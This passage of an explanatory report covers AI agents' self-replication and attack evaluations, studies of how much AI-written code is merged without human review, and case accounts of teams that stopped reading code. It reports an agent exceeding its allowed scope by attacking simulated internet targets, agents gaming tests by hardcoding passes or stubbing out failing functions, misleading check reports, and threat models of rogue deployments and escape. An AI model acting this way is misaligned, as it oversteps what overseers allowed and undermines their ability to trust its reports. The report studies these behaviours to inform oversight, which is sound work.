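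AISI then reworded the instructions to limit the exercise to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. In the exercise it often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A person who said no might have prevented some of the attacks, but the exercise didn't test this because the replies were automated.

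The 29.2% figure comes from a security exercise, not everyday work, and according to Punto Informatico the model had received a summary of earlier failed attempts before it proposed the attack. The model may also have noticed that its surroundings were simulated, which could have made it attack more freely because it thought nobody could get hurt, or behave better because it suspected a test. AISI thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. This is plausible because AISI had already disclosed that agents took unrequested actions against real people and organisations during one of its own evaluations.

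The comparison between models also mixes ability with inclination. A model must both attempt an attack and have the skill to complete it, so GPT-5.5's score of zero could reflect restraint, lack of skill or both. This mix may help explain why OpenAI found Astra better behaved than Sol while AISI found it worse. OpenAI counted flags in coding tasks, most of which offer little opportunity for an attack. Astra could overstep less often in routine work but do more damage when it does.

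### Surviving on the open internet

Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to obtain for itself what the researchers provided.

| Test | Weights in the copy | Machine | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | The agent's own | Supplied, with a GPU | Credentials supplied |
| Palisade Research, Qwen agents | The agent's own | Researchers named the targets | Break-in through planted weaknesses |
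| Palisade Research, Claude and GPT agents | Qwen's, in place of their own | Researchers named the targets | Break-in through planted weaknesses |

None of these agents had to pay for a machine. To rent one, an agent would need a means of payment and might have to pass an identity check, which models struggled with on RepliBench. It could avoid both by breaking into machines, but it would have to find poorly defended ones with large enough GPUs. The strongest models face another obstacle because their developers don't release the weights. OpenAI now encrypts Astra's stored weights and restricts access to them. Neither Fudan nor Palisade tested whether an agent could steal a hosted model's weights from its developer.

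The Fudan tests counted a copy as successful if it answered a greeting, so their success rate doesn't measure how long copies keep running. The reproduction number depends both on how many copies start and on how long each one runs before someone removes it. In October 2026, Sourbut judged in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents had already broken into outside systems and out of their test environments, but that full escape was still hypothetical.

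Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch, in remarks relayed by Albeu, that unauthorised copying may be more likely inside an AI company than on the open internet, because the company already has the servers and tools for running powerful models. METR studied this possibility with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. In a podcast summary of METR's May 2026 report, Wiblin says METR concluded that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to operate small rogue deployments within the companies. Such a deployment could use the company's own machines without renting or hacking others, but the company could switch those machines off.

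Outside experts Live Science interviewed for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks. A criminal could rent the servers, pass the identity checks and choose the targets. The agent would only have to follow instructions and would not need any tendency to copy itself.

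## Repository records, company data and surveys: how much AI code goes live unread

Laboratory tests can show what agents and reviewers can do, but not how often working teams merge code that no person has read. Repositories provide better evidence of that because they record who proposed, commented on and approved a change. Companies have also published figures about their own code, and researchers have asked developers how they check what agents write.

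### Written by AI and read by nobody

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it, according to Kainan and Hershman. The figure had been 50% the previous autumn. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Both figures measure how much code AI wrote, which doesn't determine how much went unread. By Pichai's account, engineers review all of Google's AI-generated code, but Anthropic's figure doesn't show how much of its merged code a person read.

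An approval doesn't prove that anyone read the change, either. On GitHub, a person can approve a 2,000-line change seconds after opening it. The approval may also come from a program. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found automated reviewers registered as ordinary users and had to remove more than 1,100 comments that their data had attributed to people. They also removed 1,044 supposedly human pull requests that bots or agents had created.

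Repository records can also miss code that someone did read. A developer may read an agent's edits line by line in an editor before opening the pull request, and GitHub will show no review. Kainan and Hershman point out that neither the change nor the usual inventory of a program's components records which agent session produced the code or whether a person reviewed it.

Researchers must also work out which changes an agent wrote. They mostly look for marks the tools leave, such as a branch whose name begins with "codex/", a bot account, or a line naming Claude as co-author. If a developer removes the mark, the change is counted as human. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a 2026 paper covering the public repositories of 224 organisations with AI projects, found traces of AI in only 17% of pull requests by the end of the period it studied. Anthropic claims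 a share nearly five times as high for its own code. Public and private repositories may differ, but part of that gap is probably AI work that left no trace.

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers changes to the code that sets up servers and networks, and separates agent changes that disclose the agent from "silent" ones. It counts 10,779 disclosed changes and 27,842 silent ones, so a search for openly declared agents would miss about 72% of these agent changes.

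Projects merged 87.4% of the silent changes, compared with 78.9% of human changes and 76.3% of disclosed agent changes. Within the same repository, however, silent changes were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged than human ones, and disclosed changes were 10.4 points less likely. Silent changes must have been more common in repositories that accept nearly everything. Most comparisons of agents and people have this problem, because the two don't work in the same repositories.

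### What projects accept, and how fast

Much of the research on public repositories uses AIDev, a dataset of more than 932,000 pull requests, mostly from 2025. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, used it to find 489 popular Python projects and collected 9,428 agent pull requests that those projects had merged or rejected by November 2025. The projects merged 77% of these agent pull requests. The merge rate for human pull requests stayed between 84% and 86%.

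The rates for individual agents ranged from 38% for Devin to 90% for OpenAI's Codex. After Mazloomzadeh and colleagues adjusted for differences between repositories, Codex's estimated rate fell to 73.5%, which suggests that many of its changes went to lenient projects. Claude Code had the highest adjusted rate, 84.3%, but that estimate rests on about 200 pull requests, and its lead over Codex was not statistically significant.

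Agents' changes are also merged faster. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the full history of 2,860 public repositories up to February 2026. In May 2025, the median time to merge was about 20 minutes for agent changes and about 5 hours for human changes. By early 2026, it was 2 to 3 hours for agents and about 8 hours for humans. The person who started the agent may have been waiting for the change and can read a small one in 20 minutes, but that is rarely enough time for a colleague to notice the request, understand it and object.

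In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), a study of 3,109 pull requests, projects merged 45.2% of the changes that only AI had reviewed and 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. The paper concludes that human involvement substantially improves outcomes, but it's at least as likely that maintainers don't spend time on changes they never intended to accept. Either way, many changes without a human reviewer never go live, so counting all the pull requests that no person reviewed exaggerates how much unread code ends up in use.

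### How many changes no person reviewed

Duma and colleagues studied 33,596 pull requests from AI agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a measure of popularity. They found that 61% had no recorded review, and AI was the only reviewer for 59% of the rest. In total, about 84% had no recorded human review.

That figure includes changes that projects rejected or ignored, and it has no human baseline. Whether a change was reviewed depended much more on the repository than on whether an agent or a person wrote it. When Duma and colleagues looked only at repositories where they also had human pull requests, 29% of the agents' changes had no review of any kind, compared with 35% of the human ones. Their counts imply that a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the human ones. In the remaining repositories, 74% of the agents' changes had no review.

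In those reviews, however, about 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as asking it to fix a failed check, compared with fewer than 2% on human changes. The researchers classed the rest as either human review or messages to other automation. Human review included comments like "thanks" and "lgtm", short for "looks good to me".

Agarwal and colleagues counted only merged changes, the ones that matter for unread code in use. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged changes had no human review. By February 2026 the share had dropped to about 12%, slightly below the rate of about 14% for human-written changes. The share of repositories that merged every agent change without review also fell, from 34% in May 2025 to 13%.

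However, a change could count as reviewed even if the only person in the discussion was the one who had started the agent. On average across projects and the whole period, this was true of 40.1% of agents' merged changes, and another 34.5% had no human review at all, so no second person took part in about three quarters of cases. The same was true of about half of human changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) similarly found, using a different approach, that 79.0% of merged changes made by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

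Whether those changes count as unreviewed depends on who is considered the author. If the agent is the author, the person who started it is an independent reader who can refuse the change, provided they read it. If the agent is just a tool, that person is checking their own work. Agarwal and colleagues show that independent review is more common for agents' changes than for human ones on the first view, but much rarer on the second. For the refund service, the first view is reasonable for finding ordinary coding mistakes. It works less well for mistakes in the request itself, since a person who forgot to say whether a customer may claim twice is unlikely to notice the omission in the code.

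| Source | Changes counted | Condition | Agents' changes | Human changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues, all repositories | Opened | No human reviewer | 84% | Not compared |
| Duma and colleagues, repositories with both kinds of author | Opened | No human reviewer | 70% | 69% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, February 2026 | Merged | No human review | About 12% | About 14% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, average per project | Merged | No human review | 34.5% | 30.5% |
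| Agarwal and colleagues, average per project | Merged | Nobody except the submitter | About 75% | About 52% |
| *On Autopilot?* | Merged | Nobody except the submitter | 79% | Not shown |

The two middle rows come from the same data. The 12% pools all changes from one month, so large projects dominate it. The 34.5% weights every project equally and includes the early months, when few people reviewed agents' work. Neither figure is wrong, but people can quote the lower one to reassure or the higher one to alarm.

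Projects skip review for some kinds of change more than others. Among projects that merged anything unreviewed, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' changes to tests went in without human review, as did 41% of changes that reorganised existing code and 25% of bug fixes. For changes written by humans, the rates were all between 8% and 14%. Tests probably seem harmless because customers never run them. But a team that doesn't read the code relies on its tests to catch mistakes, and models tend to repeat mistakes from their own code when they write tests for it.

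A few very active people may account for much of the difference in review rates between agents and humans. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted only formal reviews by someone other than the author, and found that AI-assisted changes received one less often, typically by 8.1 percentage points. When it gave each contributor equal weight, the gap disappeared. The rate was lowest among what the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. Their rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use, to below 30%. A company that wants to know how much of its code is unread should therefore look at its few most productive developers before the average.

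The amount of review visible in the record also depends on the tool. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged agent pull requests by hand and found no exchange of feedback and no corrections by a reviewer in 79.1% of them. Such involvement appeared in 29 of 49 Copilot pull requests but only 1 of 167 from Codex. The gap is probably partly due to Codex users who asked for corrections before they opened the pull request, since outsiders can't see those requests.

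### Whether reviewers look less closely over time

Approvals can gradually become a formality even when a team requires a person to approve every change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. It split each person's reviews at the midpoint in time and compared the two halves.

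Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think reviewers had longer queues and gave each change less attention, a pattern they call habituation.

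Yu and colleagues argue that improvements in the agents would not explain a fall in the number of reviewers' comments, because a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent would approve more often but inspect as closely as before.

This reply is weak because comments record reviewers' objections, not whether they read the code. Even the most careful reviewer would have less to comment on if an agent made fewer mistakes.

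Yu and colleagues have two better arguments for habituation. First, a reviewer's experience predicted approval and the calendar date added little, though the two are hard to separate because they rise together for any one person. Second, the same reviewers' approval rate for human changes in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so they weren't simply growing lenient. But developers may have started giving their easy tasks to agents, which would leave harder changes in the human group. The evidence fits habituation, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality, so reviewers may have been responding sensibly to better code.

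Agarwal and colleagues describe this result as the opposite of their own finding that review of agents' changes became more common. Both can be true, because Agarwal's team measured whether any person took part in review, while Yu's looked at what people did during review. Projects could have started reviewing more of the agents' changes while spending less effort on each.

Some evidence suggests that people put more effort into reviewing each AI-generated change than each human-written one. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were careful, or that the code needed more correction.

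### What happened inside companies

Unlike a public project, a company can order its developers to use AI and observe the results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a company with a "2x mandate", a target of doubling output. AI-written changes grew to about 90% of the total. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

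The share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The total number of changes also grew, so the number without a human review rose much faster than their share. For every 100 changes in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. If the later percentage applies to the higher volume of 310 changes, about 99 had none, nine times as many. The company's reviewers didn't get any faster, and it kept up by sending work around them. Late in the period, it began letting AI review and automatic approval handle some changes.

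This is the clearest case so far of a company producing more code than people can read, though it is only one company and it had set out to produce more. Even there, a person reviewed about two thirds of the changes. Reviewers left about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on other changes by the same author in the same month, and the AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

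The mandate didn't obviously lower code quality. AI-written changes were about as likely to be merged as others. At the company's April 2026 level of AI use, each developer made an estimated 1.8 times as many changes but only 1.4 times as many reverts (changes that undo an earlier one), or about a fifth fewer reverts per change.

Data from customers of Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, show a very different result. Incidents (failures in use) per change rose by 242.7%, to about 3.4 times the earlier rate. This before-and-after comparison doesn't include similar teams that didn't adopt AI, so it can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period, such as new products, staff cuts or stricter incident reporting. Faros also has a commercial interest in the finding, because companies would want its software if AI were causing trouble.

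The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a revert and an incident are different events. If an agent's change makes the refund service pay some customers twice, the shop records an incident. It can then undo the change, which counts as a revert, or have an agent write a correction within minutes, which doesn't. As corrections become easier, teams may revert less even if their changes cause more failures. Reverts also depend on someone noticing the fault and tracing it to a particular change, which becomes harder when fewer people have read the code.

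Other explanations are possible. The mandate study covers one company, which expanded AI review as its output grew, while Faros combines data from many companies whose safeguards presumably vary. An overloaded server or an outside supplier can also cause incidents without any faulty change.

The most likely reason seems to be that the two sources count different things, but neither is enough to confirm this. Confirming it would require a company to publish both its reverts and its incidents, and to compare teams that used agents heavily with similar teams that did not.

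Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found another gap, between writing code and putting it into use. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Reviewers might be holding back the extra code, or developers might be putting about twice as much work into each release, since a release can contain any number of changes. Much of the extra code may also have been for things that few people wanted. We can't tell from the number of releases whether more unread code is going into them.

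### Tracing a fault back to the change that caused it

Reverts and incidents show that something went wrong, and researchers work backwards from the repair to find out whether an agent's code was responsible. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues searched project histories for commits (saved sets of edits) whose descriptions contained words like "fix", "crash" or "broken". For each one, a program found the earlier commit that had written the lines the repair changed. If that commit belonged to an agent's pull request, the researchers counted the pull request as having introduced a bug.

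The researchers compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones, matched by repository and period. They also divided each repository's time with agents into four equal parts. In every part, a smaller share of the agents' changes than of the human ones had introduced a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last part, and even there it was negligible. The results give no sign that agents' merged changes are more prone to bugs than people's, but they cover only what popular Python projects accepted in 2025, after rejecting nearly a quarter of the agents' pull requests.

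The agents' bug rate also fell between the second part and the third. The researchers suggest that reviewers or agents had improved, but the newer changes had also been in use for less time when the study ended, so people had fewer chances to find bugs in them.

The same method can trace security vulnerabilities. Public databases list known vulnerabilities and often link to the fix, so researchers can find the lines that the fix replaced, identify the commit that wrote them and check it for marks of an AI tool. The resulting count is a minimum because it leaves out private code, undiscovered flaws and agents' changes that carry no mark. It also tends to miss flaws caused by missing code. If an agent writes Django's password check without the slow dummy calculation, the fix adds lines, and there may be no faulty line to trace.

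A rising count would also be hard to interpret. It could mean that AI code is getting more dangerous, there is more of it, or people have become better at finding flaws. Even a perfect trace would show only who wrote the vulnerable code, not whether anyone reviewed it, because a person may have read it carefully and missed the problem.

### What developers say they do

Repositories don't record whether someone read code in an editor, so researchers also have to ask developers. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work at least once a week, 12 of them daily. The researchers and 12 of the 17 developers work at Microsoft. The researchers had wanted a broader group, but confidentiality agreements made people at other companies reluctant to talk.

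The developers supervised agents by setting limits before giving them a task, planning the work with them, watching them run, and reviewing the results. Only the last resembles the review that repositories record, so a developer could spend an hour supervising an agent and leave no trace of it on GitHub. The person who started the agent can do all four, which fits the large share of changes in the public data that nobody else looked at.

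Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found agents' code difficult to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. The researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient oversight rather than perfect oversight. That may be a sensible use of time for routine work, but passing tests is not a sound guarantee, since maintainers in METR's study refused about half of the patches that had passed their tests. The interviews can't show how common this habit is because the researchers deliberately chose experienced, heavy users at well-funded companies. The researchers expect less experienced developers to have more trouble.

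Agarwal and colleagues drew on a far larger set of already published opinions. They gathered 38,709 Reddit discussions and web articles, used a language model to discard irrelevant ones, and took a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. Language models then labelled the claims in each document and attached a supporting quotation to each label. The researchers used these to build, largely by hand, a diagram of 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

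The 3,100 documents are useful for finding out what mechanisms developers believe in, but they can't show what share of developers hold a given belief, because the writers weren't answering a survey. People who write about AI and code review tend to be enthusiasts, critics or companies with something to sell, and AI may have written some of the documents. Agarwal and colleagues tried to balance the articles by searching for opposing views in pairs, such as one query on how AI changes code review and another on why it hasn't.

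Their most common story is that agents produce more changes than reviewers can read closely. One writer said of an engineer with 200 AI-written changes to review that "they're skimming, not reading". At the company with the output mandate, however, reviewers commented more on AI-written changes.

Many writers also say that AI code is harder to judge because it looks tidy. Clumsy code often alerts a reviewer to a human beginner's mistakes, but an agent may write an incorrect refund calculation in clean, conventional style. Others say this tidiness has made them more suspicious and that they now read AI code more slowly. Both reactions are plausible, and they would have opposite effects on the repository figures.

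A third concern is that reviewers who skim learn less about the code, which makes them worse at reviewing the next change and more inclined to skim again. Bainbridge gave a similar warning about plant operators. For code review, this is a hypothesis that developers find convincing but Agarwal and colleagues didn't test.

Developers disagree most about whether AI should review code without people. Supporters say it catches real faults, especially ones that involve several files. Opponents say it produces false alarms and misses problems such as two processes interfering with each other under heavy load. Some would have people review only important changes, much as Monperrus proposes. The public data suggest that many projects already do this informally, although the large share of unread tests shows that the changes they regard as routine aren't always safe to leave unreviewed. Some teams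 have gone further and dropped human review as a matter of policy.

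## Accounts from teams that stopped reviewing code

When a team stops requiring people to read its code, it needs another way to decide whether a change is fit to merge. Four accounts from 2026 describe the alternatives. A team at OpenAI used AI reviewers and automatic rules, and the security company StrongDM used tests that its agents couldn't see. The operator of a healthcare platform used AI reviewers and tried each change herself. Jarred Sumner, who had agents translate the programming tool Bun into another language, could compare the result with the original program.

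### From prompt to merge at OpenAI

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that Lopopolo's team at OpenAI began in late August 2025 under the rule that people would write none of the code. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote everything, including the tests and the release tools. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines and the team had merged roughly 1,500 changes. The team grew from three engineers to seven, and hundreds of people at the company had used the product.

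An engineer starts a change by describing the task. If the task is to fix a bug, Codex reproduces the bug in a private copy of the application and records a video of the failure. It writes a fix, uses the application to check whether the fix works, and records a second video. The private copy has its own logs and performance measurements, so an engineer can ask for a startup time below 800 milliseconds and Codex can measure whether the application meets that target.

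Codex then opens a pull request, reviews its own work and asks other agents to review it. It revises the change until all the AI reviewers approve it, repairs any build failures and often merges the change itself. Its instructions are to involve a person only when a decision needs human judgement. Engineers may read the change but don't have to.

The AI reviewers are less strict than this loop suggests. Lopopolo said in an April 2026 Latent Space interview, *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, that the coding agent at first acted on every comment, and some changes never settled. The team therefore let the agent postpone or reject comments, and also told the reviewers to lean towards merging and leave out minor problems.

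The code must also follow rules that programs check automatically. The team divided each part of the product into layers, such as data types, business logic and screens, and code may depend on other layers in one direction only. In the online shop, the refund screen could use the refund calculation, but the calculation couldn't depend on the screen. Other rules limit the size of files and standardise names and log entries. When code breaks a rule, the error message includes instructions for the agent to fix it. Codex wrote these checking programs as well. The rules keep the code orderly, but code that follows them can still contain errors, such as one that refunds a customer twice.

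Few checks can block a merge. If a test fails only some of the time, the team often reruns it later instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo argues that waiting slows a team more than correcting mistakes does when agents work much faster than people can check their work, though he says merging this way would be irresponsible on a slower team. His argument holds for mistakes that a later change can undo, but repairing the code, however quickly, doesn't undo the leak of a customer record.

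OpenAI's team had some protection against this because its product is a desktop application that it doesn't deploy automatically. Lopopolo told Latent Space that a person still prepares each release and that a person must approve a short trial of the application before it goes out to users.

### Drift, and the review that remained

Codex imitates the code it finds in the repository, including the bad code, so clumsy solutions multiply and the code base drifts from the design its engineers intended. For a while, the team spent every Friday cleaning up. According to Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), which covers a talk Lopopolo gave in London, the problem began when a third engineer joined and changes arrived faster than the team could review them.

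The engineers turned their recurring complaints into written principles, such as using shared helper code instead of writing a new version each time, and checking the format of incoming data instead of guessing it. Background agents now look for code that breaks these principles and propose repairs. A person approves or rejects each repair, usually in under a minute, and the agents take those decisions into account on their next run. Lopopolo doesn't report how much drift remains, and he says nobody yet knows how the design of such a code base will hold up over several years.

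The engineers' knowledge of the code also went out of date. Lopopolo said he had often lost track of its state. A colleague once replaced the component Codex used to operate the application, and he went on using it without noticing. Richardson's term "cognitive debt" fits this well. The team holds a 45-minute meeting every day, largely to keep everyone informed.

The team stopped requiring a person to read each change before it was merged, but people still read some of the code. Lopopolo said in his Latent Space interview that most human review now happens after merging, when he looks at a sample of the code much as the technical head of a 500-person organisation would. Some descriptions of the project go further than he did. Latent Space advertised the interview with the words "0% human review", and ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026), apparently a summary of the London talk, also reports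 no human code reviews, but adds that people reviewed complex plans and interface definitions before a merge.

Tessl also reports that output rose from 3.5 merged changes per engineer per week to 70. Lopopolo's February article gives the earlier figure as 3.5 per day, or about 17 in a five-day week, so the increase was probably fourfold rather than twentyfold. A million lines over 1,500 changes averages about 670 lines per change. At 70 changes a week, or 14 per working day, an engineer would need about 20 hours to read each day's changes closely at the pace in Khojah and colleagues' experiment.

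### Tests the agents cannot see

StrongDM sells software that controls who can access a company's systems. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how a three-person team there has worked since July 2025. People specify what the software should do, but they are not allowed to write or review the code.

The team found that its agents made little progress without tests and cheated on the tests they were given. An agent can pass a narrow test by writing a function that always returns "true". In the refund service, a function that approves every request would pass a test that includes only valid requests. An agent can also rewrite a test to match its faulty code if the test is stored in the same repository as the code.

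McCarthy's team responded by writing "scenarios", each of which follows a user through a whole task. In one, a customer might return one of two shirts, receive half the money and then claim the same refund again. The team often keeps scenarios outside the code base. An agent that can't see a scenario can't edit it or write code that works only for that case. McCarthy compares scenarios to a held-out set in machine learning, the examples that researchers keep out of a model's training and use to test it.

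This protection can weaken over time. If agents revise the code each time a scenario fails, they gradually learn what the hidden scenarios require, much as researchers can overfit a model to a held-out set by using it too often. The team would need to keep writing new scenarios. McCarthy also says only that scenarios are "often" outside the code base, so the agents may be able to see some of them.

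A language model judges the results. StrongDM's products contain AI agents whose behaviour varies from run to run, so the team replaced pass and fail with a "satisfaction" score, the share of all observed runs that would probably satisfy the user. If 100 of 1,000 runs of the refund service included an attempt to claim a refund twice, and 20 of those attempts succeeded, the score would still be 98% if every other run was satisfactory, even though one in five attempts at this fraud had worked.

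An average is especially risky for access control, because an attacker can look for the one case that fails and repeat it. The team could give such cases a separate limit, but McCarthy doesn't mention one. He also doesn't give the team's scores or say how high a score must be before the team releases the software.

### Simulated copies of outside services

StrongDM's software works with outside services such as Slack and Okta, which manages employees' logins. The team wanted to run thousands of scenarios an hour, more than those services allow, and to test failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services. So it built simulated copies of six services, which it calls the Digital Twin Universe.

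Willison (2026) writes in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that, as he understood it, the team made each copy by giving an agent the service's public documentation and having it write a program that imitated the service's interface. Jay Taylor, who created the copies, added that they had to work with the most popular libraries that other programs use to communicate with the real service. The team's agents did not write those libraries, so the team can use them to check the copies.

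However, they check only the functions they use, and the real service may behave in ways its documentation doesn't mention. Suppose a simulated payment provider rejects duplicate refunds and the real one accepts them. The refund service could pass every scenario and still refund customers twice. An occasional run against the real provider's test system would catch this, so simulated services are better used alongside such tests than in place of them.

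Willison, a programmer who helped create Django, had seen the team's work in October 2025 as one of a few invited guests. He likens the hidden scenarios to an outside testing team, which is an expensive but very effective way to ensure quality. The product surprised him because he thought security software was the last thing anyone would build from unreviewed AI code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) stresses the same point. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI models, or about $20,000 a month, and Willison finds the approach far less interesting at that price.

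His visit is independent evidence that the agents, scenarios and simulated services existed and worked in a demonstration, but it doesn't show how the products performed for customers. StrongDM has since published about 32,000 lines of code for one of its tools, a system for storing agents' conversations, so outsiders can inspect at least that part.

### Misleading checks on a healthcare platform

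The operator of the healthcare platform couldn't have judged the code even if she had read it. Ferris and Bonilla used two interviews and six months of project records to reconstruct how she worked. The platform handled scheduling and payroll and helped with note-taking. She approved a plan before the coding agent started, and a second agent then reviewed the result without seeing the first agent's conversation. For difficult decisions, she put the same question to models from several companies without showing any model the others' answers.

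She also controlled what later agents would learn. Each agent began its session by reading a rulebook and a list of unfinished work. Agents could suggest lessons to add, but she decided which to keep. Together with her approval of every release and the barrier between agents and production data, this gave her control over everything that outlasted a session.

The worst failures were in parts of the system that she couldn't try out herself: the backup monitors, the audit that stopped unnoticed, the report that left out missing checks, and the monitor whose needless repairs disrupted the service. If only 90 of 100 checks had run and all 90 had passed, for example, the report would have shown 100%.

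Ferris and Bonilla draw four questions from these failures: whether a check tests the outcome directly, whether there is evidence that it ran, whether missing results stay visible, and whether a wrong result can cause immediate harm. A direct test of a backup would restore it and compare it with the original data. The faulty monitor could have avoided immediate harm by alerting the operator instead of starting a repair.

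The researchers also compared her checks with four public security references that she hadn't used when building them. The checks covered 69 of 84 items. That is a good result for someone without software training, although her models may have learned the references' contents from public text. The comparison also measured only whether a check existed, and several of her checks had been in place but hadn't worked.

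### Translating a program that already works

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Bun is a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Sumner originally wrote it in Zig, which leaves programmers to manage memory by hand, and his team kept having to fix the resulting crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. The translation cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do it. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that Anthropic had not yet released.

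Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on 3 of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others reviewed it and a fourth made corrections. The reviewers saw the proposed code but not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, they found code that would have freed the same memory twice. At peak, 64 agents worked in parallel.

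Some agents ran commands that set aside or discarded other agents' unfinished work. Later, when Sumner told them to make the code compile, they replaced functions with errors with empty ones. Each time, he changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. He also told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. He could correct the process because he spent most of the 11 days watching it.

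Bun already had about 60,000 tests, containing more than a million checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, a separate language, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. Sumner merged the translation only after confirming that every test had passed and none had been skipped. He had also read much of the new code alongside the old, although nobody could read a million-line change closely in that time.

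An existing program makes the task much easier because an agent that is unsure what the new code should do can usually find the answer in the Zig version. The tests also predate the translation, so the agents couldn't build their own misunderstandings into them. A team adding partial refunds has neither advantage. It has no earlier version to consult about whether a customer may claim twice, and no test can check that rule until someone decides it.

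Even with this help, the translation introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team had fixed by July. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, the Zig code updated a list inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. Zig always runs that code, but the Rust equivalent runs it only in the developers' debugging version. As a result, a feature that reloads web pages during development sometimes failed for users.

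In another case, an agent set a temporary limit and left a comment that a later phase would replace it, but no later phase did. As a result, Bun could track only 270,272 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded the limit. The AI reviewers and the test suite had missed the problem. A person who read the comment would probably have asked what had happened to the later phase.

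The translation also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version, by Sumner's count. Claude Code, which runs on Bun, switched to the Rust version in June, and he says hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, and he calls the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

### Who publishes such accounts

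| Case | Who describes it | Checks before merge or release | Who approves a release | Faults reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An engineer on the team | AI reviewers, automatic rules, optional human review | A person | No count |
| StrongDM | The company's technology chief | Hidden scenarios, simulated services | Not stated | No count |
| Healthcare platform | Two researchers | Tests, AI reviewers, the operator's own trials | The operator | Examples, no count |
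| Bun | The engineer in charge | AI reviewers, existing tests, partial human reading | Sumner and his team | 19 known |

A team whose agents ruined its product has little reason to write about it, so published accounts probably make the approach look more successful than it is. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell the agents that their employees praise, and StrongDM promotes its own tools. Ferris and Bonilla had less to sell, and they describe the most cases of checks failing. The healthcare platform's checks may have been worse than the other teams' checks, or the researchers may have asked more about what went wrong.

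None of the accounts gives a rate of faults per change that readers could compare with the rate for a team that reviews its code. Sumner gives the only count of faults, 19, which he published eight weeks after the merge, while the new version was still a preview for most users. Lopopolo estimates that his team worked ten times faster than it could have by hand, but he had no comparison team. His account covers five months and the healthcare records cover six, which may be too short a time for problems that build up over hundreds of changes to become serious.

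The accounts show that small teams can build working software for months without a person reading every change. Sumner and the engineers at OpenAI and StrongDM were specialists with unusually large AI budgets, and Lopopolo warns that other teams shouldn't expect his results without a similar investment in tools. The healthcare operator didn't have their training or, as far as the study shows, their kind of budget, but she tried out every change herself.

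In three of the four cases, people stopped reading all the code but still decided when it reached users, so those systems were not self-deploying. StrongDM's might be, but McCarthy doesn't say whether a person approves its releases.

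## Incident reports: outages, unauthorized releases and self-spreading code

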